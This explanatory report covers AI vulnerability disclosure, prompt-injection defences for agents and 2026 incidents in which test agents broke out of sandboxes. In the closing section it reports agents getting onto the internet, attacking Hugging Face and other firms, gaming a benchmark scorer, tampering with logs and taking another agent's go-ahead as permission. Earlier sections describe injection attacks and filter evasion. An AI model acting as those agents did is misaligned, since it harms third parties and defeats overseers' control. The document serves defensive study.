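A programmer fixes the memory bug by adding a check on the length of the file name and releasing a new version. Customers get the fix by installing that version.

The supplier of the language model could retrain it to ignore instructions in e-mails, but retraining is expensive and could make the model worse at its job, and the fraudster can reword his message. The firm can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a person to approve any attachment sent to a new address. Security specialists call this mitigation, as opposed to a fix, and they do it routinely, as when they keep a vulnerable file-sharing service off the internet because they cannot patch it. For the T-shirt,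 Spring and colleagues suggested either a rule about what people wear or infrared cameras, because a pattern of heat is much harder to make than a printed one. Musser and colleagues expect companies to keep running AI systems with known flaws more often than they would ordinary software.

That makes it hard to decide when to publish. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret to give the maker time to release a patch. If no patch is coming, publishing the flaw helps fraudsters, but keeping it secret leaves customers unaware that they need extra protection. For the forwarding flaw, the researcher could reasonably wait until the firm has added the approval step, then publish the general method without the exact wording.

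In 2020, Spring and colleagues wrote that researchers who study attacks on machine learning tended to publish results without warning the people who made or used the algorithm. This did little harm when the target was a laboratory model, but it can harm the customers of a commercial product. Some researchers have since adopted the security community's approach of notifying those affected. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), researchers told the affected providers about each failure they found in language models and sent them prompts and responses so that they could reproduce it. They published their scoring rules and edited prompts but reserved the full transcripts for providers and reviewers. This protects users, but other researchers cannot fully check the work.

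### The argument for extending the existing system

Most participants in the 2022 workshop that led to Musser and colleagues' report thought that CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many flaws in AI. They saw the four differences as complications that did not justify a separate system. The report's definition of a vulnerability, taken from CERT/CC, already covered more than coding errors.

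Piao and colleagues explain this view by comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database behind it runs the command. Customers whose data leaks hardly care whether the attacker exploited a database or a language model.

There is also a precedent in medical devices, which once seemed a poor fit for the security community's methods. Spring and colleagues describe how regulators and an information-sharing group for the health sector gradually built the necessary relationships. Spring and colleagues hoped that CVE numbers would similarly give machine-learning researchers and security teams something concrete to discuss, but they did not firmly recommend issuing them. These two sources are not fully independent, because Spring also helped organise the workshop.

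### The argument for a new one

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Mind the Gap* that adapting existing procedures is "doomed to fail". Two of the team, Bieringer and Grosse, had also worked on the interviews with start-ups.

Bieringer and colleagues' best argument is that security teams use a CVE entry to identify a flaw that one product has and other products, or later versions, do not. Almost every model is vulnerable to altered inputs, so a team could not act on an entry that reported this weakness. The researchers would rather collect information on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, and how.

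Secrecy is another difficulty. Anyone with a copy of the attachment program can check a report about it, but companies often keep their models and data confidential. Bieringer and colleagues propose finding the underlying cause of a flaw and demonstrating it on a public model. For example, if a particular string of text makes a private language model repeat its training data, researchers could show the same effect on an open one, and other suppliers could then test their own models. This requires knowing the cause, which they admit may be hard or impossible to establish.

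Because many flaws in AI models have no fix, one proposal is for organisations to gather harmful inputs and release them in batches called "disclosure datasets". Developers could use each batch when they next strengthen their models. An independent body would receive reports, verify them and protect the confidential parts.

A bug in ordinary software has one CVE number, however many times criminals exploit it. This weakens the argument by Bieringer and colleagues that AI will overwhelm the existing system because every altered input could be a separate incident. Batches would suit model suppliers better than the firm with the e-mail assistant, which needs to know about the forwarding flaw now. A new body would also have to earn the trust and routine use that CVE has gained over a quarter of a century. Their preference for an independent body does have a practical basis, since MITRE warned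 in April 2025 that US government funding for the CVE programme was about to run out.

Much of the disagreement arises from how people describe the flaw. "This assistant sends invoices to strangers" describes a problem with an owner, an affected version, a severity and at least a partial remedy, so the existing procedure can handle it. "Language models follow instructions in the text they read" describes a problem with none of these, so the existing procedure is of little help. The case for extending that procedure seems stronger for flaws in products than for weaknesses that many models share, where the case for a new procedure is stronger.

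In practice the two sides have moved closer together. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 by Longpre and another group of colleagues, called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to pass reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI is an online form meant to provide part of this. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. A reporter must give only six answers but can give many more. The form then produces a report that works with CVE and can go to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. CERT/CC staff and two members of the team that had called adaptation doomed helped write the paper.

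Longpre and colleagues had tried prototypes with security researchers but did not yet have evidence that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They say flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its equivalent for software. Although the form may save a researcher from filling in five others, the recipients may still not act on her report.

### What companies accept

Many companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws through bug bounties. Others have a disclosure policy that promises no money. Piao and colleagues collected the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products up to August 2025. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting any flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI. Among companies that supply models, about half mentioned it.

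The policies that did mention AI often listed the problems they would and would not consider:

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
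| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies accept reports of traditional security failures, such as one customer reading another's data, but are less willing to accept reports that describe only what a model wrote. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argued that such problems do not suit a bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic, however, expanded its bounty programme to include jailbreaks.

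The researcher reporting the forwarding flaw should therefore describe the stolen invoices first and then explain the prompt. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept such a report. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no rule about AI flaws but still fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

Bounty programmes generally pay at least as much for reports about AI as for reports of other flaws. Of the 33 programmes that accepted reports about AI and published their rewards, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

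### Who hears about an attack?

CVE records flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Several other collections record incidents, in which something has gone wrong. According to Bieringer and colleagues, in June 2025 the OECD's monitor of AI incidents had more than 4,500 entries and the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000. The AI Vulnerability Database had 53 entries, and MITRE had 31 case studies. Only one of the nine collections they compared dealt solely with AI security, and most drew on news reports and research papers.

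The collections rely on the news, which affects what they contain. Piao and colleagues matched 320 incidents to companies in their sample and found that 26% involved discrimination and toxic content and 15% involved misinformation. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about problems like these. Attacks are probably undercounted, because a firm that has lost invoices to a fraudster will prefer to keep quiet, while a chatbot's insults soon end up in the newspapers.

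Firms may be more willing to talk in private. Hospitals and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, in which members warn each other about attacks. At the 2022 workshop, participants from companies and government said they would benefit from regularly discussing attacks on AI, but that no trusted forum existed. MITRE has since started an initiative for sharing information about AI incidents, and in January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a guide to collaboration on AI security. Eight of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined coordinate with other organisations. But they found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw.

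Legal duties to report may not fill this gap. Bieringer and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause. A report on the stolen invoices could satisfy such a rule and still omit the sentence that tricked the assistant, which another company would need to test its own product.

### Can a researcher get into trouble?

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone who sends the assistant an e-mail has arguably not done that, because anyone may write to it. Musser and colleagues found it unclear whether many attacks on AI would count. The Act also forbids causing damage without authorisation, and damage includes impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A researcher who poisons a model's training data could therefore be at greater legal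 risk than one who asks the model strange questions.

The workshop advised against changing the law to cover attacks on AI. Malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws, and a broad new offence could easily criminalise people who look for flaws in good faith. Their usual protection is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the others. About a fifth of all the companies in their sample, including those with no policy, offered a safe harbour.

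Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so to test the forwarding flaw safely, the researcher needs permission from both the firm that sells the assistant and the supplier of its model. She should also use invented invoices and send them to an address of her own.

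## What does building security into an AI system from the start involve, and how well does it work?

Security by design means making security a requirement from the first design decision. The firm that sells the e-mail assistant could respond to the forwarding flaw by requiring a person to approve any attachment sent to a new address, but it could also have set that rule before selling the first copy. The argument for security by design rests on three claims about AI. There is good evidence that a model cannot reliably enforce its own restrictions, mixed evidence that early choices about data and access determine much of the later risk, and little evidence that late fixes cost more than early ones.

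### Testing the argument

Nobody seems to have measured how much more it costs to fix a security flaw in an AI system late than early. A late fix plausibly costs more when it requires retraining, but other late fixes are cheap. For example, the firm could probably add its approval rule in a few days without changing the model.

An experiment at Microsoft gives some indirect evidence. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. They added checks that block risky actions, such as a bank transfer, once an agent has read text that an attacker could have written. They put the checks on an ordinary agent and on FIDES, an agent they had designed to keep such text away from the model that chooses the actions. The table shows the percentage of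 tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks added | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks and the ordinary agent 42%. FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the checks rarely got in the way and the underlying model, GPT-4o, struggled with the extra steps. Designing for the checks therefore made it possible to complete some tasks that they would otherwise have blocked, but both agents were far below the 84% that the ordinary agent averaged without checks. The experiment counted tasks and did not measure what either approach costs in money.

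The evidence that a model cannot protect itself is much stronger. Nasr and colleagues got past most of the twelve defences they attacked, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *AutoDojo* that an attacker needs few resources to get past such defences. Their attacker cannot look inside the model and does not know which defence it faces. Over six rounds, a language model writes a hostile text, is given its success rate, and revises it. PIGuard, a filter built to detect prompt injection, had stopped every standard hand-written attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks using the revised texts succeeded.

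Some newer models resist attacks much better. The hand-written attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. But if each attempt independently had that chance of success, a fraudster who sent 1,000 e-mails would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences depend on the current kind of language model.

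Early decisions about access matter. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the worst result of an attack on a model that uses tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An assistant that cannot send email, for example, cannot be tricked into forwarding invoices. The firm that runs the assistant can still withdraw a permission later, at least if its customers have not come to depend on it. Choices about training data are harder to reverse, because a model keeps what it has learned until someone retrains it. The evidence that these choices matter comes mostly from demonstrations of particular poisoning attacks. It would be more convincing to compare systems whose developers chose the data carefully from the start with systems whose developers did not.

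### Ten principles from 1975

Security engineers still use the principles for protecting information in computer systems that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. In his 2018 lecture, Papernot asked what ten of these principles would mean for machine learning. The principles' common themes are simplicity and restriction, which make a design less prone to error.

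| Principle | What it requires | An example in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule allows it | Withhold an answer when the model is unsure |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to everything | Control who can query the model, and verify where its data came from |
| Least privilege | Give each component only the access its task requires | Cut off the system's access to its training data once training ends |
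| Separation of privilege | Require two keys instead of one | Combine models trained on independently collected data, so that poisoning one source is not enough |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Use a slower, more robust model for strangers' queries and a faster one for trusted users |
| Economy of mechanism | Keep protections small and simple | Train on adversarial examples before trying something elaborate |
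| Open design | Do not depend on secrecy | Assume that an attacker can copy the model |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protections easy to use correctly | Show people why the system rejected an input |
| Work factor | Compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources | Do not rely on a puzzle that cheap human labour can solve |
| Compromise recording | Keep reliable records of break-ins | Log queries that suggest someone is probing the training data |

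Some security principles are hard to apply to a model. A fail-safe default needs a reliable sign that something is wrong, and the model's own confidence is unreliable because an attacker can often choose an input that raises its confidence in a wrong answer. High confidence means only that the model rates one label above the others available to it. Papernot suggested looking up the training examples that the model represents most similarly to the new input, and rejecting the input if their labels differ.

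He also proposed a fail-safe default for systems that keep learning after release, such as spam filters. Each time new mail arrives for training, the operator trains a candidate version and tests it on held-out messages. If its performance has changed too much, the operator discards both the candidate and the new mail. An attacker can still poison such a filter, but only gradually.

Recording a compromise is harder still. A hospital can log who opened a patient's file, and that log is often enough to identify a break-in. A company that rents out a model can log every query, but Papernot did not know how to tell a thief copying the model from an ordinary customer.

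The principles are easier to apply to agents, because an agent affects the world through tools, and ordinary software can check each use of a tool without analyzing how the model works. For the e-mail assistant, a fail-safe default would block any message that no rule permits, and complete mediation would require software to check every message against the rules. Least privilege would deny access to the sending tool to any component that only needs to read.

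### One assistant, designed twice

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worked through the design of an e-mail and calendar assistant. In their threat model, users have no reason to attack their own assistant, because it can do only what they could do anyway. The attacker is an outsider who can send e-mails, attachments and calendar invitations, and who may want to extract information, send messages in the user's name, or hide messages from the user.

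Before choosing defences, a security engineer can carry out an architectural risk analysis. The engineer draws the parts of the system and the paths that data take between them, then asks at each point what an attacker could read, change or send. The drawing for the firm's assistant would include the user's request, the mailbox, the company's files, the model and the tool that sends mail. It would show that only the model stands between a mailbox anyone can write to and a tool that can send mail to anyone. An engineer could spot this before anyone wrote code, and without knowing how the model works.

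Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's e-mail and send the summary to her manager. In one of the e-mails, the fraudster tells the assistant to forward the latest invoices.

In the first version of the assistant, a single model receives the request and the e-mails as one text. The developers have told it to ignore instructions in e-mails and may have added a filter such as PIGuard. If the fraudster finds wording that gets past both, the model calls the sending tool and nothing checks the call.

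The second version works differently:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: fetch the e-mails and call them A, ask another model to summarise A and call the result B, then send B to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The planning model refers to A and B by name and never sees their contents.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads A and writes B.
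4. Before B goes out, the software checks the recipient and the contents against the company's rules.

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. Debenedetti and colleagues turned the idea into a working system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the split protects the plan but not necessarily the data the plan uses. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to "whoever requested it", the second model would have to find the address in the e-mails, and the fraudster could supply his own. CaMeL therefore also records where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks those records before using a tool.

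FIDES attaches similar labels. A label says whether a piece of data is trusted and who may read it. When the software combines several pieces, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If $R(x)$ is the set of people allowed to read $x$, then for a summary $B$ of two e-mails $A_1$ and $A_2$

$$R(B) = R(A_1) \cap R(A_2)$$

Suppose Anna and Ben each e-mailed only the user. Only she may read both e-mails, so a strict rule would stop the summary from reaching her manager. The designer has to decide whether her request should override the rule, and that decision depends more on how the company works than on anything technical.

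In the second version, the fraudster can no longer obtain the invoices by e-mail, because the model that reads the e-mail has neither the invoices nor a way to send them. The e-mail can still corrupt the summary, so the manager might read that a supplier has changed its bank account and pay the fraudster. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could bar untrusted text from outgoing messages, but the assistant could then not send anyone a summary of outside mail.

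Other requests are harder because the right action depends on what the e-mails say. If the user wants the assistant to add any proposed meeting to her calendar, the planning model has to find out whether there is one. Costa and colleagues suggest asking the second model a question that it can answer only with yes or no. The fraudster can still cause a false yes, which would put a bogus meeting on the calendar, but he cannot fit an instruction about invoices into a one-word answer. Separating instructions from untrusted text no longer works if the user tells the assistant to do whatever a colleague asks in her latest e-mail, because the instructions are then in the untrusted text.

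Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that share the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. The second version of the assistant combines two of these patterns by using two models and writing a program in advance. In a simpler pattern, the model commits to a fixed list of steps before it reads any untrusted text.

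The other three patterns restrict the agent more. In the first, the model only translates a request into one of a few prepared commands and never receives the results. In the second, a separate model examines each file. For example, if the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, each model answers only whether its file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself included. The third removes the user's words before the model writes its reply, so a customer cannot talk a car dealer's chatbot into offering a discount.

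Human approval, the firm's original remedy, is useful with any of these designs. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that reviewing a message, which is easy at a desk, is much harder when the assistant reads it aloud. Even a careful reviewer can miss information hidden in invisible characters.

### How well such designs work

Systems like CaMeL and FIDES guarantee that hostile text cannot trigger a forbidden action, whatever it does to the model, as long as the labels and rules are correct. That condition is demanding. *SPA* (2026), which describes a related system, notes that CaMeL's security depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

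In the tests by Costa and colleagues, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks. FIDES without checks allowed 21, about as many as a much simpler defence that removes unneeded tools at the start of a task. With the checks, AgentDojo's software counted three successes, but the team examined and rejected them, leaving none. The team rejected results such as attacks that altered some text but left the agent's actions unchanged. By that standard, the false summary about the supplier's bank account would not count as a successful attack, though the company would still lose its money.

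Accounts of CaMeL agree that it is secure but differ on how much useful work it prevents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this loss as comparatively modest. Ma and colleagues compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of their five models. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. Agents without any defence also fail some tasks, so CaMeL's protections are responsible for only part of the 33% of tasks not completed.

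The most demanding test is *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which extends the approach of FIDES to agents that use a web browser. A web page can contain a shop's own text, a stranger's review and a customer's card number, so SPIDES relies on the site's operator to label each part. The agent sees a placeholder instead of the review. If untrusted text has influenced an action the agent proposes on a site where the user may have an account, SPIDES requires approval first.

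The researchers assumed that every attack on a model works, so whenever a model read untrusted text, they let the attacker choose the model's output. SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks with each of five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and completed between 67% and 86% of ordinary tasks. A rival system that asks for approval only when data move between websites let through 53% to 73% of the attacks.

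This is strong evidence that the design works when its assumptions hold. But the researchers built the 28 websites themselves and labelled every part correctly. They also assumed that the user can always tell a dangerous approval request from a harmless one. Real site operators would have to add the labels and keep them accurate as their pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the information that sites already provide for blind users, which suggests that the amount of work is manageable but that companies may not do it thoroughly.

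Other systems show a similar trade-off between security and task completion. In *APPA* (2026), none of 720 attacks succeeded, though the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% even if the attempts were independent. The agents completed 64% to 77% of their tasks. With enforcement off, comparable agents completed 90% to 92.5%, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) replaces sensitive data with reference numbers before the model sees it and checks permissions in separate software. Ma and Schmid report that 0.64% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded.

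The results are weaker when developers adapt a design to a different setting. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified controls that screened an agent's computer commands, based on CaMeL and on Progent, a system that limits which tools an agent may use. Neither clearly reduced the number of successful attacks. The Progent-based control also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with reported figures. Only one added defence, a model trained to resist injection, measurably helped. These results suggest that copying one part of a secure design into an existing agent may achieve little. They are not evidence against CaMeL itself, because the test did not use the full version.

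These designs also take more resources to run. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, say that CaMeL's use of two models effectively doubles the number of calls to a model. They estimate that having the second model examine ten e-mails could take more than ten seconds, and they expect large companies to struggle with separate policies for hundreds of tools. They also describe a leak that CaMeL does not necessarily prevent. If an assistant loaded a web page once for every unpaid invoice, whoever ran the page could count the invoices without reading them.

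### Three objections

Papernot thought that security by design faced a more basic obstacle in machine learning. To verify that a system is secure, an engineer needs a precise statement of what it is supposed to do. Papernot could say informally that a model should perform its task correctly and do nothing else, but nobody knew how to turn this into a formal specification. People often use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. Some of the usual software checks do not help much either. Programmers often measure how many lines of code their tests have run, but almost any input runs nearly every line of a neural network's code, so this measure reveals little about what the network has learned.

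Privacy is a partial exception, because researchers have a precise definition of it. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, so an attacker who studies the model learns very little about whether that person was in the data. Papernot hoped for a similar guarantee for security in general.

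Designs such as CaMeL avoid part of this problem by specifying what the system may do instead of how the model should behave. For example, ordinary software can enforce a precise rule that invoices may go only to addresses in the accounts department. No comparable rule exists for whether a summary is honest, so the fraudster can still mislead the manager.

Another objection is that people want assistants for the vague requests that these designs handle worst. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left for the agent to find out. With no defence, their hand-written attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43% of the time when the user had specified everything, 64% when the agent had to look up details such as an amount, and 88% when the user had left the choice of action to the text the agent would read. Against PIGuard, their improved attack succeeded on 17% of fully specified requests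 and 54% of the vaguest ones.

Three of the systems that restrict an agent's actions (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept attack success rates at or below 11% for every kind of request in the AgentDojo tests. Progent and DRIFT did so partly by giving the agent only read-only tools when the request was vague, so it often could not do what the user wanted. On a second, more open-ended set of tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed about 47% without a defence and 7% with Progent.

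With ROPE the figure was 43%, so the loss is not inevitable. But several members of Ma's team had also developed ROPE, so independent tests would make this result more convincing.

Asking the user for approval recovers some of the lost tasks, but it takes time and attention. SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task. Someone who gave it 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests, and after a few weeks might well approve them without reading them. The test could not measure this because of its assumption that the user always decides correctly.

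The third objection is that the supplier of a general-purpose model does not know what its customers will use it for, so it cannot write their rules. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They ask which narrower agents people can build safely today, and their patterns prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. For the e-mail assistant, this leaves most of the work to the firm that connects the model to a mailbox and knows who should receive an invoice. The supplier can still train the model to resist hostile text, so that fewer attacks succeed, including those that produce false summaries the firm's rules cannot catch.

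A company that wants to sell one agent for every purpose has no such solution. It can restrict the agent and lose customers, ask users for frequent approvals, or accept that some attacks will succeed.

### What governments and standards bodies ask for

The NCSC regards prompt injection as a risk that companies will have to manage by designing, building and operating their systems carefully, because no product can remove it entirely. Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection because a language model can't separate instructions from data as reliably as a database can. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. The designs with two models try to provide a similar separation from outside the language model.

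NCSC therefore prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special authority that an outsider tricks into using it for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes its advice that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. This advice is unusually blunt for official guidance, and it would rule out the first version of the e-mail assistant for any firm that could not tolerate losing its invoices. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that NCSC also mentioned a proposal for stronger protection whose own author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

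According to Infosecurity Magazine, NCSC's recommended steps follow a technical specification on baseline security for AI from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI has also produced a full European standard, EN 304 223. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A customer could, for example, make compliance a condition of buying the assistant. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is also voluntary, as are the guidelines on secure AI development that NCSC, its American counterpart CISA, and other countries' agencies issued in 2023.

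Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and it lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that their makers must address where appropriate. It does not prescribe a design, and its requirements have not yet taken effect. "High-risk" covers uses such as selecting job applicants and deciding who gets credit. An assistant that summarises e-mail would probably fall outside the definition, so Article 15 would not stop the firm from selling either version.

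## Why do AI safety and cybersecurity experts read the same incidents differently?

Least privilege and reliable records are as useful in a developer's test environment as in the e-mail assistant. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Many AI safety researchers took this as a warning about the models, while many security practitioners thought the companies had neglected ordinary precautions. By 20 October, TIME had covered the argument in *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), which described two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

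### What the companies disclosed

All four companies were testing how well their models could attack computers. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws that an agent has to turn into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got onto the internet and traded discoveries on an improvised message board. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, to look for material that would help them pass the test.

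Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found this out only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. By then the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

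OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. When the agents caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it didn't know about the message board. They repaired the damage and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

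OpenAI had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) therefore treats the incident mainly as a failure of monitoring and governance.

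On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real companies. Anthropic had searched more than 141,000 test runs and found that a testing partner had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that reached 15 systems. Two of the companies first heard about the break-ins from Anthropic. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with the partner.

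Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems after a similar mistake. On 18 September, Google disclosed an incident from a test in May. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* reports that the testers had given a fictional target a domain name that belonged to a real company, and that their test environment was open to the internet. Google's model Gemini got into the systems of three companies.

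### The safety reading

Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, within the limits they intend. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, saw the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment. The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* quotes him calling it a "wake-up call". He said controlled tests had shown for months that agents will cheat and deceive to pursue unintended goals, and he expects more such attacks if development continues as it is. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

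Cotra had seen the evidence first-hand. To write *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. According to Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026), within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs.

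This work was both forbidden and useless. The agents had read that the scorer would check how they found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not check this. Some agents had the answers the scorer required days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face.

Some agents also recognised that they were going too far. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, and carried on. Another hesitated for the same reason until a third agent posted a go-ahead, which it accepted as permission. A few refused to take part. It is hard to attribute all this to a badly configured network, since some agents mentioned the limit in their reasoning before breaking it.

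OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead broke into the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Similar attempts became more common as a training run progressed. The agents also seldom gave up on an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from this group.

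If the model learned this habit in training, the habit would carry over to the next environment. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) cites researchers who say, for this reason, that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### The security reading

Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, was unimpressed, telling Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that his team had seen such breakouts in 2019. A prototype agent on a co-founder's home network had got past a misconfigured firewall and begun scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin described an agent that tried to break out of its exercise because the answer might be stored outside. Armadin learned to give agents rules of engagement. Both recommend treating an agent like an untrustworthy employee, with limited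 permissions and a log of everything it does.

Practitioners who share this view were more surprised by the companies' behavior than by the agents'. OpenAI had set its agents to attack computers, with fewer safeguards than its customers get, and nobody was watching closely. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits, quoted in Dandotia's *When the agent escapes*, called the result "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Aviv Nahum, head of Above Security, told Axios that the incidents reflected "preventable security mistakes".

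Several of these critics sell protection for AI agents, so they could gain if companies decide they need more of it. OpenAI also has an interest in how people see the attack. It first called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", which makes its models sound powerful and its lapse easier to excuse. In its later report, OpenAI is more candid and says the incident should never have happened.

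Experts don't always read the incidents as others in their profession do. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio for work on deep learning, regards them mainly as engineering failures, according to The Standard's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. On the security side, Anna Collard of the training company KnowBe4 said in ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros* that nobody had previously documented agents coordinating an attack in this way. In a talk covered by SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026), Carlini, who now works at Anthropic, advised security specialists to think "very differently" about their problems.

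Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a model's goal. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* reports Salvatore Stolfo's remark that none of the models "went rogue", because they pursued the goals that people had assigned. This is true in one sense, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. But a safety researcher considers limits on the agent's behavior part of the assignment, so an agent that passes the test by stealing from a third party has the wrong goal. A security practitioner expects an attacking program to try every route, and builds the limits into the environment.

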